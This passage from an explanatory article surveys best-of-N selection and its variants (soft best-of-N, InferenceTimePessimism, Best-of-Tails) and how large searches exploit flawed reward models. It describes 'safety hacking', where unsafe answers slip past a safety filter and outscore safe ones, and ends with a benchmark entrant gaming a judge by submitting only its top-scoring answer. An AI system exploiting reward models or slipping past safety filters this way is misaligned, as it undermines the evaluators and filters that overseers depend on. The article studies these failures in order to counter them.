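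All three versions need true scores for a calibration set. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use. The set may have to be large, because the effect of a large N depends on very few answers. At N = 512, the winner comes from the top 0.2% of answers 64% of the time, and a set of 1,000 answers to a prompt contains only about two such answers. The result also applies only to the policy, evaluator and kind of prompts used for the calibration set.

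The first experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was wrong only for the highest-scoring answers. Even when it was wrong for just the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ had about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N for N of about 50 and above.

The second experiment used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model supplied the true scores for 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When exploitation occurred, the researchers could find a setting for each method that stopped at or near the peak true score. The best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy, in cases where the proxy was misleading throughout. These results show that a good stopping point exists, but the true scores came from the same model that had labeled the training data, and few developers have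 that many true scores.

### A limit that holds for any N

InferenceTimePessimism, a method from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separates the size of the search from the pressure it applies. Unlike the penalties on individual unfamiliar answers, it limits how far the whole distribution of selected answers can move. Its measure is the chi-squared divergence,

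$$D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the policy's probability of writing answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after selection, and the average is over the policy's ordinary answers. Squaring the ratio makes it expensive to raise a rare answer's probability many times over.

Maximizing the score minus β times this divergence multiplies each answer's probability by a weight:

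$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy score, β sets the caution, and λ is now a cutoff that makes the average weight equal to 1. The program estimates λ from N scored answers. It then accepts each answer in turn with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

Suppose a policy writes only four answers, each 25% of the time. The table shows how often each method would return each answer after a very large search.

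| Proxy score | Best-of-N | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 75% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

If scores lie between 0 and $R$, no answer can become more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the limit is six. An exploit that appears in 1% of the policy's answers can then make up at most 6% of the results, however large $N$ is. Best-of-500 could return it 99% of the time. The KL penalty common in reinforcement learning is much looser because its weights grow exponentially with the score. With the same $R$ and $\beta$, it allows an answer to become up to 148 times as likely.

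Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, the expected true quality stays above a floor that doesn't fall as N grows. The floor is higher if the reward model is accurate on the policy's ordinary answers and if the policy already writes good answers fairly often. No other method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a substantially higher floor than this one does with the best β. Quality can still decline toward the floor as N grows. The best β also depends on the reward model's error, which the developer usually doesn't know.

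The researchers tested the method with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy compared with taking a single answer. They set N to 8,192 and picked the best β for each case.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
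| Llama-RM, 3B | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism turned a loss into a small gain. With ArmoRM, it reduced the improvement on GSM8K by about a sixth. That difference was well outside the margin of error, but the corresponding difference on MATH was not. For the other policies, many differences were not statistically significant.

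The comparison also favors pessimism because the researchers tuned β but not N. When they tuned N too, best-of-N did about as well. They expected this because their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong. In these tests, pessimism therefore mainly helps by protecting against a badly chosen N.

### Gains that pessimism gives up

The limit on how much more likely an answer can become applies equally to exploits and to rare good answers. If one answer in 1,000 solves a problem, a system with a sixfold limit returns a solution at most 0.6% of the time, even with a perfect evaluator. Best-of-8,192 sampling with that evaluator would almost always find one.

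Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) make this criticism of InferenceTimePessimism in *Best-of-Tails*. In their experiments on math and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024, the method avoided the decline that best-of-N shows at large N, but it stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable. The ArmoRM results above suggest the same. However, the paper gives the method's weights as proportional to the score, without the cutoff λ. In the four-answer example, that version would return the top answer only 45% of the time, while the original returns it 75% of the time at β = 0.2 and always at β = 0.1. If their experiments used the simpler formula, they overstate the problem.

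Best-of-Tails sets the level of caution separately for each prompt, based on the highest proxy scores in the batch. If many answers score close to the maximum, it uses nearly linear weights, as InferenceTimePessimism does. If very high scores are rare, it uses nearly exponential weights, as soft best-of-N does. In the experiments, it reached higher peaks of true quality than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline in true quality seen with best-of-N.

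The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers. It also uses only proxy scores, so it can't distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare exploit with the same score. When high scores are rare, Best-of-Tails searches more aggressively whether they come from excellent answers or exploits.

Sriraman and Block partly revise the case for InferenceTimePessimism, which Block also worked on. They measure success by how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one instead of by average quality, so a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. They prove that under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. They also prove that the chi-squared method can miss the target by more than a simpler rule does, with no limit on how many times larger its shortfall can be.

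That rule picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the answers. With 1,000 answers and $M = 20$, it picks one of the top 50. No answer becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it was before selection, so a larger N no longer optimizes the score harder. If 1% of answers use an exploit that outscores everything else, the rule with $M = 20$ would pick one of them about 20% of the time. The developer has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N isn't a concern.

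### Searching past a safety filter

Many systems discard answers that a safety model rates as unsafe and then return the highest-scoring answer that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that a fixed safety threshold can protect less as N, the number of sampled answers, grows. They use "safety hacking" to mean selecting an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

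A larger batch is more likely to contain a safe answer that passes the filter, but it also gives unsafe answers more chances to outscore the best safe one. If the highest reward scores belong to unsafe answers, the chance of returning one approaches 100% as the batch size N grows, even when the filter makes very few mistakes.

In a simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed a filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the accepted unsafe answers as for the accepted safe ones. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the share fell to zero by N = 32.

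Wachi and colleagues then sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers with a strict threshold of 0.95, and the Beaver reward model ranked those that passed. A separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe. Among prompts with at least one accepted answer, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256.

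With the same answers and filter but a Skywork reward model, the share fell to 6.8% instead. At N = 256, about 1.6% of cases with either reward model had no safe answer to choose. The difference came from unsafe answers outscoring safe ones, in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A developer who tests only the filter would miss this difference.

The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, limits rewards to a fixed range and applies the chi-squared weights to the answers the filter accepts. In the simulation, the range was 4 and β was 1, so no accepted answer could become more than five times as likely. Unsafe answers made up 2.5% of those accepted, so at most 12.5% of selections could be unsafe at any N. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. Lowering β to 0.02 raised it to about 15% at N = 8,192.

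With Beaver, this method returned unsafe answers at close to the rate of a random choice among accepted answers. With Skywork, it returned them more often than ordinary selection (8.7% compared with 6.8% at N = 256), because Skywork ranked safe answers higher and the method limited the benefit of that ranking. The method also can't correct the filter's mistakes, so lowering the baseline requires a better filter.

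### When someone else controls the search

Lowering N makes an exploit less likely to appear among the sampled answers, but it doesn't change how often the evaluator accepts the exploit when it does appear. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the developer controls how answers are produced. The limits above also assume that the program draws answers independently from a fixed policy. A program that revises its answers after seeing their scores could reach an exploit in fewer attempts, and Wachi and colleagues leave that case open.

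Someone entering a public benchmark can generate 100,000 answers, score them with a copy of the judge or a similar model, and submit only the highest-scoring one. The operator can't limit this by tuning N or β, because the operator receives a single answer and has nothing to select from.
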